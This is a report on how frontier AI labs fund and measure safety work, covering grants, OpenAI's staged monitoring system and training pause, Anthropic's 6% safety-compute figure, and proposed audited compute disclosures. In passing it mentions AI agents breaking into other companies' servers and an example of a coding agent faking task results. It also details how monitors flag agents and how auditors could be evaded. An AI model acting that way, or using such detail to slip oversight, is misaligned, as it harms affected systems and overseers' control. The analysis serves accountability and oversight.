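OpenAI had no say in choosing the projects. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains that its grant let the institute fund more of the proposals that the institute's experts had already approved. At the average award of about £450,000, OpenAI's contribution would pay for 12 projects. The company argues that labs are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, while outsiders can explore theory that fits no company's plans. The fund covers fields such as game theory, cryptography and computational complexity. Such work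 could matter a great deal if today's training methods turn out not to scale, and a lab working to a product launch schedule is unlikely to do much of it.

No backer has promised to pay for a second round, so a researcher who needs five years to work on a problem can't rely on a fund like this. Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project* reported that a second round would open in summer 2026, but the institute now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme that year.

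Other OpenAI grants fund safety only in a broad sense. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) offered up to $2 million and drew more than 1,000 entries. Chalfant's *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (2026) reports that the company gave $1 million to 14 policy projects in August 2026, with up to $1 million more to follow. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents these awards as keeping a promise made four months earlier. Both programmes may be worthwhile, but counting them as alignment research funding would inflate the total.

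### Free access, credits and fellowships

Labs can also give researchers API credits, which pay for use of a model through the interface that customers' software connects to. With credits, a researcher can ask a model thousands of questions and count how often it deceives the user. Credits don't usually let anyone read the model's internal activity, so they are of little use for interpretability research. The Alignment Project offers its grantees API credits and also cloud computing, on which they can run and modify models of their own.

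Outsiders generally get access only to released models. The AI Safety Fund's first round of grants paid only for research on deployed models, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The models that worried staff at OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 had not been released.

Credits cost a lab less than their stated value. If each dollar of compute brings in seven dollars from customers, as was roughly the case for Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026, then $1 million of credits costs the lab about $140,000 in compute. The cost is higher when the lab is short of capacity, because it must turn away paying customers to serve the researchers.

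In September 2026, OpenAI made the largest pledge of access so far. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion in subsidised models, training and technical support to organisations that protect essential services from cyberattack, more than 130 times OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project. But this work is not alignment research, and the pledge's cost to OpenAI depends on how the company prices its own models. Some of the organisations will presumably become customers.

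A fellowship combines money and access with supervision by experienced researchers. Granted AI's *OpenAI Research Grant* lists an external safety research fellowship for which OpenAI invited applications in 2026. Anthropic also has a fellows programme for outside researchers. Fellows are easy to count and their papers are usually public, but what they can study depends on the compute each one gets. Fellowships also help a lab find people to hire, which may be good for its safety research but can leave fewer outside researchers to criticise the lab.

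### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, could outspend all these programmes. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing for 2025. The $167 billion is almost entirely OpenAI shares and rights to shares. The foundation started 2025 with about $14 million on hand and gave away about $41 million that year, nearly all of it to community nonprofits for purposes such as AI literacy.

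In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", its term for reducing the risks of AI. It set no timetable for spending the money, Euronews noted that December. In March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion within a year, and Fortune (2026) reported that Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, would run the resilience programme.

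The foundation has kept to the nearer target. By early December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). These totals cover all its programmes, including disease research, and the share for AI safety is not public. The OpenAI Foundation is not classed as a private foundation, so it is exempt from the US requirement to pay out roughly 5% of assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion.

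In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba wrote in mid-2026 that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants and would share the details soon. The grants cover four areas: biological threats, cyberattacks, the effects of AI on young people, and model safety, which includes alignment research and independent testing. He said OpenAI's early team had thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, which he now considers "only one part of the puzzle". That view is reasonable for a foundation, but it means a large sum for resilience may include only a little alignment research.

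Four months later, the recipients still seemed to be unannounced. On 1 October, the latest item linked under AI resilience on the OpenAI Foundation's home page was Zaremba's essay. The same day, the foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) named all 163 local nonprofits that would share a separate $50 million.

The foundation's independence is also in doubt. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's first year under its new structure, reports that only two of the foundation's 11 directors don't also sit on the company's board. They are Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined in September 2026. The other nine oversee grants for testing AI models while owing duties to a company that sells such models. No published evidence shows that this has influenced a grant, but outsiders couldn't tell if it had, because the recipients haven't been named.

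### OpenAI's monitoring and the August 2026 pause

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes two steps the company had taken for safety since the Hugging Face attack: pausing some training and adopting a more expensive monitoring system.

OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then reviewed each workload separately. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Meanwhile, engineers isolated workloads from the internet and from one another, attacked their own systems to find weaknesses, and extended monitoring.

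Other training continued, although headlines such as *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) suggest a wider stop. Besides the largest planned run, many Astra workloads were still on hold on 18 August because they had not yet moved to more secure environments. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first. For some weeks, then, secure environments for experiments were scarcer than chips. The company wrote of "great cost and delays" but gave no figure.

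OpenAI had previously concentrated its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on frontier training runs, and had left some work with tools uncovered. The new system operates in stages:

1. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces.
2. If they pick up something suspicious, automated investigators examine the model's actions, any visible reasoning and the whole sequence of events. These use much more compute.
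3. The system aims to alert staff within 30 minutes.
4. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, a class below Astra. For Astra, it covers any use with tools. OpenAI estimates that the system uses compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", and says this varies substantially between workloads.

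The 20% figure applies only to the work that the monitoring system covers, as Constantin (2026) correctly notes in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. eWeek wrote of a 20% increase in overhead "during development", which is easy to misread as a fifth of everything OpenAI spends on building models. Even within a reinforcement learning run, the figure applies only to inference, when the model produces its attempts, and not to the computation that then adjusts the model.

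Let *m* be monitored inference divided by all of OpenAI's compute apart from the monitoring itself. Then

monitoring's share of all compute = 0.2 × *m* ÷ (1 + 0.2 × *m*)

Monitoring takes just under 2% of the total if *m* is 10%, about 9% if *m* is 50%, and 16.7% if OpenAI monitors everything. The company has not published *m*.

The 20% is also unrelated to the 2023 pledge, which set aside part of a fixed stock of compute for research. Monitoring is a safeguard that may catch a model breaking into another company's servers, but it doesn't show anyone how to train a model that wouldn't try. The compute it needs rises and falls with the amount of work OpenAI monitors. In August OpenAI was estimating how much compute monitoring takes, an amount it would be glad to reduce. If engineers found a detector that worked as well with a quarter of the compute, the 20% would fall to 5% without making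 anyone less safe, whereas the same cut to a research budget would end most of the experiments.

Monitoring could still use as much compute as OpenAI pledged for alignment research. If *m* were 6%, monitoring would take about 21,000 of the H100-equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, slightly more than a fifth of its estimated stock two years earlier. OpenAI could then meet the looser 2024 wording of its pledge through monitoring, without doing any alignment research.

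### Checking, withdrawal and work the lab would do anyway

| Commitment | What outsiders can check | How easily the lab can withdraw it | Would the lab have done the work anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants through a shared fund | Recipients and total awards, rarely each lab's payment | Hard once it has paid, easy before the next round | Mostly no |
| A lab's own grants | What the lab or the recipients choose to publish | Easy until it signs the awards | Often no, though the lab picks the topics |
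| Credits and free access | Whether researchers have access, but not what it costs | Very easy, by closing the account | Partly, since access also attracts customers |
| Fellowships | Number of fellows and their papers | Easy between cohorts | Partly, since labs recruit from them |
| Foundation money | Tax filings, many months late | The assets must stay charitable, but the purpose and pace can change | Mostly no |
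| Monitoring | Almost nothing | Easy unless a law or contract requires it | Largely yes |
| A training pause | Little beyond a late release | The lab decides when it ends | Partly, since OpenAI had to repair its systems |

The commitments outsiders can best check are small. OpenAI's $7.5 million for the Alignment Project would cover about 80 minutes of its planned compute spending for 2026, which was $50 billion. The institute's published list of projects is good evidence that the money is funding real research, but very weak evidence about OpenAI's priorities.

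Monitoring scores poorly in all three columns, yet it may prevent more harm in the next year than all the grants combined. OpenAI has little choice but to monitor agents that break into other companies if it keeps training them, so this spending deserves less credit as generosity than a grant of the same size. Customers and others whose systems the agents could reach have no reason to care whether the spending is generous, but they need to know whether the monitoring works. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Register that the company would not pass the cost directly to customers, which gives it an incentive to economise on monitoring.

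OpenAI could let outsiders judge the system without revealing how its detectors work. Each quarter it could publish the fraction of tool-using runs the system covered, the number of serious alerts, and how often staff paused a run within the 30 minutes. Outside assessors working in the company's offices could check those numbers against the logs.

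## What labs report about the share of compute that goes to safety

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July went to safety research. This was apparently the first such figure that any frontier lab had published for its own work. It isn't directly comparable to the 20% OpenAI promised in 2023, because the two are shares of very different totals and Anthropic left out a good deal of work that other people would call safety.

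### Anthropic's disclosure

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. It came out days after Dario Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, and Anthropic expected the numbers to change if labs agreed on one. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process".

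The first two measurements give some idea of the research that the compute is used for. Anthropic took about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how far AI had taken it over. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, Claude was leading about 26% of the work by August, up from less than 1% in February, though it did none of it with full autonomy.

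Anthropic also analysed more than a billion decisions that its agents made in August and found that its real-time monitors had blocked about one in 47,000. A second system checks what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people review the 50 or so most urgent.

The compute figure covers a single week, so it can't show a trend. A lab's research compute changes from week to week as large training runs start and finish. Suppose safety experiments use 6 of a lab's 100 units of research compute and a large training run uses 30. If the run ends and its chips are switched to serving customers, the same experiments make up 8.6% of the remaining 70 units. Anthropic describes its numbers as a snapshot and, according to IT之家, still considers the measurements prototypes.

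In absolute terms, 6% is a lot of compute. Epoch AI's median estimate of Anthropic's stock at the end of 2025 was 1.19 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch's spending estimates for that year suggest that about 60% of the company's compute went to research. At 6%, safety research would get about 43,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 30,000 to 62,000 because the stock is uncertain. A fifth of OpenAI's stock at the end of 2023 was about 20,000. Anthropic was therefore probably giving safety research about twice the compute that the most natural reading of OpenAI's pledge required, and perhaps more, since Anthropic's stock had grown by July.

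### What counted as safety research

Anthropic's figure excludes safety research that also improved capabilities, as well as the compute that runs its safety classifiers, the models that check for misuse. IT之家 reports that Anthropic calls the estimate conservative for these reasons.

The first rule excludes a lot of alignment research. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it less likely to do something harmful, and also easier to sell. If such work counted as safety, a lab could raise its safety share by renaming projects it was going to run anyway. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would also much rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI progress. Their definition is meant for limiting capabilities research, so they expect companies to reframe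 projects to fall outside it. If disputes over the boundary proved too difficult, they would consider counting even narrow safety work as capabilities.

Because the counting rule is this strict, the 6% works better as a minimum than as an estimate of the total. It leaves out mixed-purpose work, and nobody can tell from it how much of that work Anthropic did. If another 10% of Anthropic's research compute had gone to projects that helped both safety and capabilities, a more generous rule would have produced 16%. The 6% is a minimum only if all the work it counts is safety research, and outsiders have to trust Anthropic's classification on that.

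Anthropic's choice of the stricter rule makes the figure more believable, because a company that wanted the number mainly for publicity would have included the mixed work. But Anthropic had less reason to inflate the figure than it might seem, since a low share fits its position that the numbers would change if labs slowed down together.

The reason to leave out safety classifiers is that they are safeguards, not research, and Anthropic's research total, the denominator, doesn't include their compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which proposes audited compute reports, sorts work in much the same way. Its example company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 4% for other research and 4% for safeguard classifiers. The other research is 5.9% of the company's research compute, very close to Anthropic's share. Adding the classifiers to both the numerator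 and the denominator would raise that figure to 11%, even though the company's work hadn't changed.

### The second figure, about 12%

Anthropic also reported a figure of about 12% for the same week, but press accounts disagree about what it measures. According to IT之家, about 12% of the compute used for AI-driven research (research that AI performs) went to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* describes the figure as the size of AI-driven research, which would mean that such research used about 12% of all research compute.

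If IT之家's reading is right, Anthropic was directing its AI researchers towards safety about twice as much as its research overall. If EconoTimes' reading is right, AI-driven research used twice as much compute as safety research, and the figure doesn't show how much of that AI-driven research concerned safety.

Both figures can be true. If 12% of AI-driven research is safety research, AI-driven research can take up at most half of all research compute, since otherwise its safety work alone would exceed the 6% total. If it took up 26%, to borrow the August figure for work that Claude leads, safety would account for about 3.9% of the compute used by the remaining research, which is plausible. It is also plausible that AI leads a quarter of the tasks but uses only an eighth of the compute, because many tasks consist of writing code or analysing results and need few chips.

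The surrounding details support different readings of the 12% figure. IT之家 writes that the compute shares are conservative because Anthropic did not count mixed-purpose work as safety, which makes sense for both figures only if both are safety shares. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic discussed two ways of using compute to control the pace of AI development, reserving some for safety work and limiting the share available to AI research agents. A lab considering such a limit would want to know how much compute its agents were already using, which is what EconoTimes takes the 12% to be.

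Neither account quotes Anthropic's own sentence, so the disagreement remains open. The 12% is not Anthropic's overall safety share under either reading. Both accounts agree on what the 6% means, so it is the better figure to cite.

### Spending is not effort

IT之家 also reports Anthropic's warning that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so the share of compute that goes to safety doesn't directly measure the company's effort on it. A researcher can spend a month reading the transcripts of a misbehaving agent and use almost no chips. The people who review Anthropic's 50 most urgent transcripts each week add nothing to the 6%, although the whole monitoring system depends on their judgement. Westover and Sheffield treat work that needs little compute as negligible. That makes sense for restricting capabilities research, but it would be a poor way to judge a safety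 programme.

Making a safeguard more efficient can lower the published share. Suppose a lab uses 60% of its compute for research, including 3.6% for safety research, and another 4% for safeguard classifiers. Safety research is then 6% of its research compute. If its researchers cut the classifiers' compute use by three quarters without losing accuracy, they free 3% of the lab's compute. If the lab gives that 3% to capabilities research, the safety share falls to 5.7%. The lab then appears to care slightly less about safety, although its researchers have done useful safety work and the public is as well protected as before. Wasting compute on badly designed safety experiments would raise the share and make the lab appear to care more.

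The share of compute that goes to safety is still useful to know, because some safety experiments need many chips, as the Superalignment team found. A low share doesn't prove that a lab has neglected safety, but a share that falls for several quarters, together with complaints from safety researchers that they lack chips, is fairly strong evidence of neglect. A second figure for how researchers divide their time would help outsiders distinguish neglect from safety work that takes little compute but a lot of researchers' time.

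### OpenAI and the other labs

OpenAI published its account of research acceleration on 6 September 2026, eleven days before Anthropic's disclosure. It said it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI gave detailed figures for how much its staff used agents, but didn't report the share of compute that went to safety.

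OpenAI classified its agents' output with a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. The scheme helps show which stages of research AI has taken over, but it can't show what share of the work goes to safety because it doesn't separate work by purpose. An experiment on whether models hide their goals goes through the same phases as an experiment on making them better at mathematics.

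OpenAI reports that most Astra-class experiments between 20 July and 6 August tested safety and security improvements, which is the closest its account comes to giving a safety share. But OpenAI's restrictions had just cut its reinforcement learning compute sharply. Many of these tests were also steps towards restarting training, so a lab that cared only about capabilities would have run some of them too.

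Readers could easily put several published percentages side by side as if they measured the same thing:

| Figure | Work it covers | Total it is a share of | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, about 6% | Safety research with no capabilities benefit | Research and development compute | 13–20 July 2026 |
| OpenAI, 1–2%, according to people close to the team | The Superalignment team | The company's compute | 2023–2024 |
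| OpenAI, a majority | Tests of safety and security improvements | Reinforcement learning experiments on Astra-class models | 20 July–6 August 2026 |
| OpenAI, roughly 20% | Monitoring of models | The inference that OpenAI monitors | August 2026 |

With research at 60% of Anthropic's compute, its figure works out to about 3.6% of the company's total. That is still higher than the 1% to 2% reported for Superalignment, but Anthropic's figure covers safety research throughout the company, while OpenAI's covers one team. Other groups at OpenAI also did safety research, and nobody has published how much compute they used.

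OpenAI also wrote that it and other companies should have to report publicly on their progress towards recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems develop their own successors. A law requiring such reports could demand detailed information about the pace of research without making companies disclose how much of it concerned safety.

Labs have a reason to keep research data private. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic described the aim as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable objection to publishing details of experiments, but it hardly applies to the share of compute that goes to safety. A rival that learns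 that 6% of Anthropic's research compute went to safety doesn't learn how to train a better model or how many chips Anthropic has.

One lab's example can also persuade others to publish. After OpenAI published the long-term trend in its models' pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any further training, Anthropic responded with its own. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls OpenAI's article a valuable contribution because labs rarely share such data. Loss measures what a lab got from its pretraining compute but doesn't measure how it divided the rest. If rivals responded to Anthropic's 6% figure by publishing their own, outsiders could begin to compare labs, although IT之家 notes that a fair comparison would also need a common method and independent checks.

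Readers can't use the public documents described earlier to calculate what share of compute Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI gives to safety, but this isn't evidence that the shares are low. DeepMind could be giving safety a larger share of its research compute than Anthropic does.

### Counting publications

When a lab has not published the share of its compute that goes to safety, people look for a substitute they can count. Headcounts are hard to compare because companies define safety staff differently. Publications are easier to use because anyone can collect them and check their topics.

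A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong estimated how much of three labs' published research concerned safety. Its author collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, dating from 2016 to 2025, 86 from Anthropic's, from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers from DeepMind's publications index, which began in 2023. The author used a Google model, Gemini Flash 3, to estimate from each title the probability that the publication concerned safety, capabilities or something else. The author then rounded each safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a curve for each lab to estimate how the chance that a new publication concerned safety had changed over time.

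| Lab | Sample | Trend in safety's share | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 59 blog posts | Rising | Few posts, and apparently a higher bar for publishing one |
| Anthropic | 86 blog posts | Clearly falling | Omits posts that appeared only on its separate alignment blog |
| Google DeepMind | 233 papers | Rising slightly | Includes much science unrelated to frontier models |

The result contradicted the labs' reputations. The author concluded that Anthropic's standing as the safety company came mostly from its work around 2023, and that someone judging only by recent output might rank it level with OpenAI. He considered the count accurate but doubted that it was closely related to what he wanted to know. The confidence intervals for the three labs overlapped or nearly did. A short blog post counted as much as a paper that took a large team a year, so he suggested using preprints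 and weighting them by the number of authors. He also thought the fall at Anthropic might only mean that its product teams were publishing more.

One reader found a more serious problem, which is that the count missed the separate alignment blog where Anthropic publishes much of its safety research. The reader listed 15 missing posts and said there were many more. If 30 of the 86 posts counted had concerned safety, adding those 15 would raise the share from 35% to 45%. Many of the missing posts are from 2025, at the end of the period, where omissions do the most to create a downward trend. The author agreed that he would need to make a second version. Until someone does, the count doesn't establish that the share fell at Anthropic.

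The larger problem is that labs choose what to publish, and collecting every publication would not solve it. Another commenter pointed out that labs release very little of the research that improves their frontier models, because it would help competitors. Sharing safety research hurts them less. If a lab with 1,000 capabilities projects and 60 safety projects published 2% of the first and half of the second, readers would see 20 capabilities papers and 30 safety papers. Safety would make up 60% of the lab's publications but less than 6% of its projects.

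The same effect distorts trends. If a lab publishes less of its capabilities research, the safety share of its publications will rise even if it does no more safety research, which might explain some of the increase at OpenAI. DeepMind's share is biased downward because it publishes a lot on biology, weather and other sciences, which is unrelated to how it divides work on Gemini.

Publications are better evidence for narrower questions, such as whether a lab has studied a particular danger, whether its experiments used its strongest models, and whether it has stopped publishing on a subject. A reader will learn more about how DeepMind approaches interpretability from three of its papers than from the share of 233 titles that a model labelled as safety.

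The count's author considered the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index a much better version of the exercise. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, has independent experts assess the companies. Its *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) invited companies to describe practices and policies that the experts might not otherwise know about. The experts can distinguish a thorough programme from a trivial one, which a count of titles can't do. But the index evaluates safety practices as a whole, so a company could do well on it with a small research programme, or badly with a large one.

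### Figures without a source

Estimates of what labs spend on safety, as dollar amounts or percentages of the budget, also circulate without a source document. They are best ignored, even when they look plausible and no better number exists, because a reader can't find out which year they describe or whether they include compute, safeguards or mixed-purpose work.

Each of those choices can change the estimate severalfold. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026. If 60% of that went to research, and safety's 6% share of research compute in July held for the whole quarter, safety research used about $360 million of compute in three months. That would pay more than 1,400 researchers for the same period at $1 million a year each. A figure published as Anthropic's "safety budget" could therefore leave out most of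 the spending if it were based on researchers' salaries, or be much higher if it included safeguards.

Readers can evaluate a figure from anonymous sources better than an unsourced estimate. For the 1% to 2% reported for Superalignment, they can consider what the sources were in a position to know and why they might have been bitter. Even if ten articles repeat an unsourced estimate, they may all have taken it from the same guess.

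## How an outside auditor could check the figures

Anthropic's 6% comes from the company's own records and its own judgement about which projects count as safety research. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress and proposes AI policy, described a way for outsiders to check such figures. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argued that AI companies should regularly report how they use their compute, and that outside auditors should check the reports. A week later Dean and Larsen set out the steps a company could take to do this. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they aren't very confident in any one detail.

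The people who designed the procedure mainly want to slow AI development, so they designed it to catch capabilities research that a company has labelled as something else. An auditor could use the same records to calculate safety's share of compute.

Compute is well suited to auditing because it is easier to count than effort or intentions. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things outsiders could verify now or in the near future. Inspectors can measure a machine's speed, memory and connections to other machines, and only a few companies have enough chips to matter.

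### From the chips to a published report

The company first logs every job that runs on its chips in a single database. Each entry lists the type of chip, the time window and the number of chip-hours. The other details depend on the kind of work.

| Kind of work | Who started it | Details of the work | Links to other entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | The job's owner | Code and datasets | The agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents the job started |
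| Serving customers | The customer's account | Model, tokens, transcript, and whether the exchange feeds into training | None |
| Internal use of models | The access key | Model, tokens, transcript | Research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | The job's owner | Model, tokens, transcript | The work it monitors |

The links matter because agents now start so much of the work. If a researcher asks an agent to test an idea, the agent may launch three training jobs and call another model thousands of times. The links let an auditor trace all of this to one project; otherwise the calls would look like ordinary office use of a chatbot. The log is incomplete where customers' contracts forbid the company to keep transcripts. An auditor could see how many tokens those customers used, but not what for.

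Next, the company converts its different chips to one unit, such as the H100-equivalent, so that a team on old, slow chips, like OpenAI's Superalignment team, doesn't appear to have more compute than it has. No conversion ratio is right for every purpose, because a chip that is slow at training may still work well for running models for customers. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their ratios so readers can see how much the figures depend on them.

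The company then sorts the jobs into capabilities and other work, using AI classifiers and human reviewers. It also estimates how much of its compute was idle, which includes spare machines kept in case others fail, machines that are down, and new racks not yet in use.

The idle estimate lets an auditor check whether logged and idle hours add up to the company's total compute. A company with 1.19 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's median estimate for Anthropic at the end of 2025, has about 400 million H100-hours to account for every two weeks. If the log and the idle estimate together cover only 370 million, the company has to explain the other 30 million.

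Dean and Larsen suggest publishing a report every two weeks. It would contain:

- the allocation of compute and the chip-conversion ratios
- the methods the company and its auditor used
- possible mistakes, discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve, and an estimate of the error rate
- descriptions of perhaps 30 projects outside capabilities research, drawn at random in proportion to their compute.

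Under the proposal, the report would go through a channel with penalties for false statements, and a third-party auditor would then verify it. Publishing a report every two weeks would also fix one weakness of Anthropic's figure, which covers a single week. After six months, readers would have 13 reports, enough to tell a lasting change from a temporary one, such as the end of a large training run.

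### The example disclosure

Dean and Larsen illustrate the report with an imaginary company.

| Use | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Idle | 7% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% |

The last line covers exchanges with customers that the company later uses as training data, directly or in paraphrase. Dean and Larsen add it to the capabilities total, which brings that total to 66%. The line has to be separate from the 19%, because the figures would otherwise add up to only 98%.

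If "other research" is all safety research, the company can state its safety share in at least three ways:

- share of all compute: 4 ÷ 100 = 4%
- share of research compute: 4 ÷ (64 + 4) = 5.9%
- share of all compute, with safeguard classifiers included: (4 + 4) ÷ 100 = 8%

All three are correct, so a company that published only a percentage could choose the 8%, or report 4% one year and 8% the next and appear to have doubled its efforts. With the whole table, readers can calculate whichever share they want and use the same one for every company.

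The "other research" category may include more than safety research. Dean and Larsen define it as research that does very little for capabilities, which could include some product development, such as testing a new layout for an app. If product work took a quarter of the category, safety research would get 3% of all compute and 4.4% of research compute. The randomly drawn project descriptions would help readers judge how much of the category was product work.

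Safety research that also makes models more capable is counted in the 64%, where readers can't separate it from everything else. The company could report these mixed projects on a separate line with little extra work, since it would already have identified them when sorting its jobs. Readers would then learn much more about the company's safety research, and the change wouldn't weaken a limit on capabilities work.

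### Deciding what counts as capabilities research

Sorting the jobs is the hardest step. Dean and Larsen count compute as capabilities compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even when the work also improves safety. The clear cases are running experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and using models internally for any of these. They admit they can't give a precise definition, but they think the exact line doesn't matter much as long as a company can't use exempt compute to make its models much more capable.

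Westover and Sheffield want a definition that passes three tests. First, restricting the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially. Second, the restriction should still do this when companies adjust or redescribe their projects to escape the definition. Third, the definition should be simple enough for reasonable experts to agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how useful that activity is for capabilities.

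The simplest workable definition would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield reject it because they think companies should be able to use their remaining compute to improve safety, and because letting customers use models spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. So they exempt many kinds of work, including narrow safety work and narrow product development, and count the rest. They don't claim that their categories show whether a given project speeds up AI progress.

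The preference for counting too much rather than too little makes sense for a limit on capabilities research. Wrongly counting a harmless project uses up a little of the company's allowance, but wrongly exempting a project that advances capabilities lets the company expand it, and others like it, until the limit has no effect.

Two invented projects show how this would work. In the first, researchers train a coding agent to admit that it has failed a task instead of faking the result. This is alignment research by any ordinary standard, since it makes the agent less deceptive, but it also makes the agent more useful to programmers, including the lab's own. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, all of the project's compute counts as capabilities compute, whatever the researchers' motives.

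In the second project, a team writes several hundred difficult hacking tasks and runs a new model on them to find out whether it is dangerous. Testing a model doesn't improve it, so this compute is exempt. But the tasks would also be useful for reinforcement learning. If the lab trains a model on them six months later, the compute used to write them will have contributed to capabilities. The auditor could discover this only from later entries in the log, after the original report was public. Companies would therefore have to correct old reports, much as they restate their accounts.

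The coding project also suggests a side effect of limiting a company's capabilities compute. Safety projects that improve products would count against the limit, so the company would have more reason to favor safety projects that improve no product. This might be welcome, because product teams have little reason to support such projects. But it could also discourage research like reinforcement learning from human feedback, which spread because it was useful.

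### Misclassified work and hidden compute

According to Lifland, an auditor has to verify that the compute they can see is allocated as the company claims, and that the company isn't using other compute that the auditor can't see.

An allocation can be wrong without anybody lying. Researchers who want their project to be exempt will describe it in the most favourable terms, and a classifier that relies on their description will tend to agree. The random sample of projects is a good defence against this. If a fraction *q* of the exempt research compute is really capabilities work, the chance that a sample of 30 includes at least one such project is

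chance of catching one = 1 − (1 − *q*)^30

That gives 96% if a tenth of the compute is misclassified, 79% if a twentieth is, and 45% if a fiftieth is. In the example disclosure, a tenth of the exempt research is only 0.4% of the company's compute, so even small abuses would probably come up within a few reports. These figures hold only if a reader who sees a misclassified project recognises it. The company writes the descriptions, so the auditor would have to compare some of them with the logged code and data.

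Hidden compute is harder to find because no entry in the log leads to it. A company could rent chips through a partner or use a rival's public model for some of its research. It could also disguise its own research as customer use and then retrieve the results, which would be especially easy through an account whose transcripts it doesn't keep. To find hidden chips, an auditor would have to compare the log with outside evidence, such as purchase records, cloud bills and data centres' power use.

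Dean and Larsen don't think their basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under a strict limit would have strong reasons to evade it. They estimate that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% even under that pressure, but the company would have to accept much closer inspection than the basic procedure involves. No frontier lab appears to have completed such an audit, so the estimate hasn't been tested in practice.

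An error of 6% would be tolerable for Dean and Larsen's purpose. If it means six percentage points of all compute, an auditor could easily distinguish the 66% for capabilities in their first example from the 20% in a second, where the company has slowed down. The error would be much too large for measuring the safety share, since six points is more than the whole 4% for other research. If the error is instead 6% of the capabilities total, it is about four points, which is still as large as the safety share.

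A claim about safety compute is easier to check than a limit on capabilities compute, because a company has no motive to hide safety research that it wants credit for. To confirm that at least 4% of compute goes to safety, an auditor can examine the projects that make up the 4% and ignore how the company classified the rest.

Hidden compute also distorts a reported safety share less than a reported capabilities share. Suppose a company has 100 units of visible compute and secretly uses another 10 for capabilities. If it reported 4% for safety, the true share is 4 ÷ 110, or 3.6%. If it reported 20% for capabilities, the true share is 30 ÷ 110, or 27%, which would break any limit set near 20%. An audit too weak to enforce a slowdown could therefore still show the public whether a lab was keeping a promise like OpenAI's.

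### What outsiders have seen at Anthropic

The nearest thing to such an audit so far is METR's assessment at Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work.

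METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, not how the company divided its compute, so its findings don't confirm the 6%. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty is large, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

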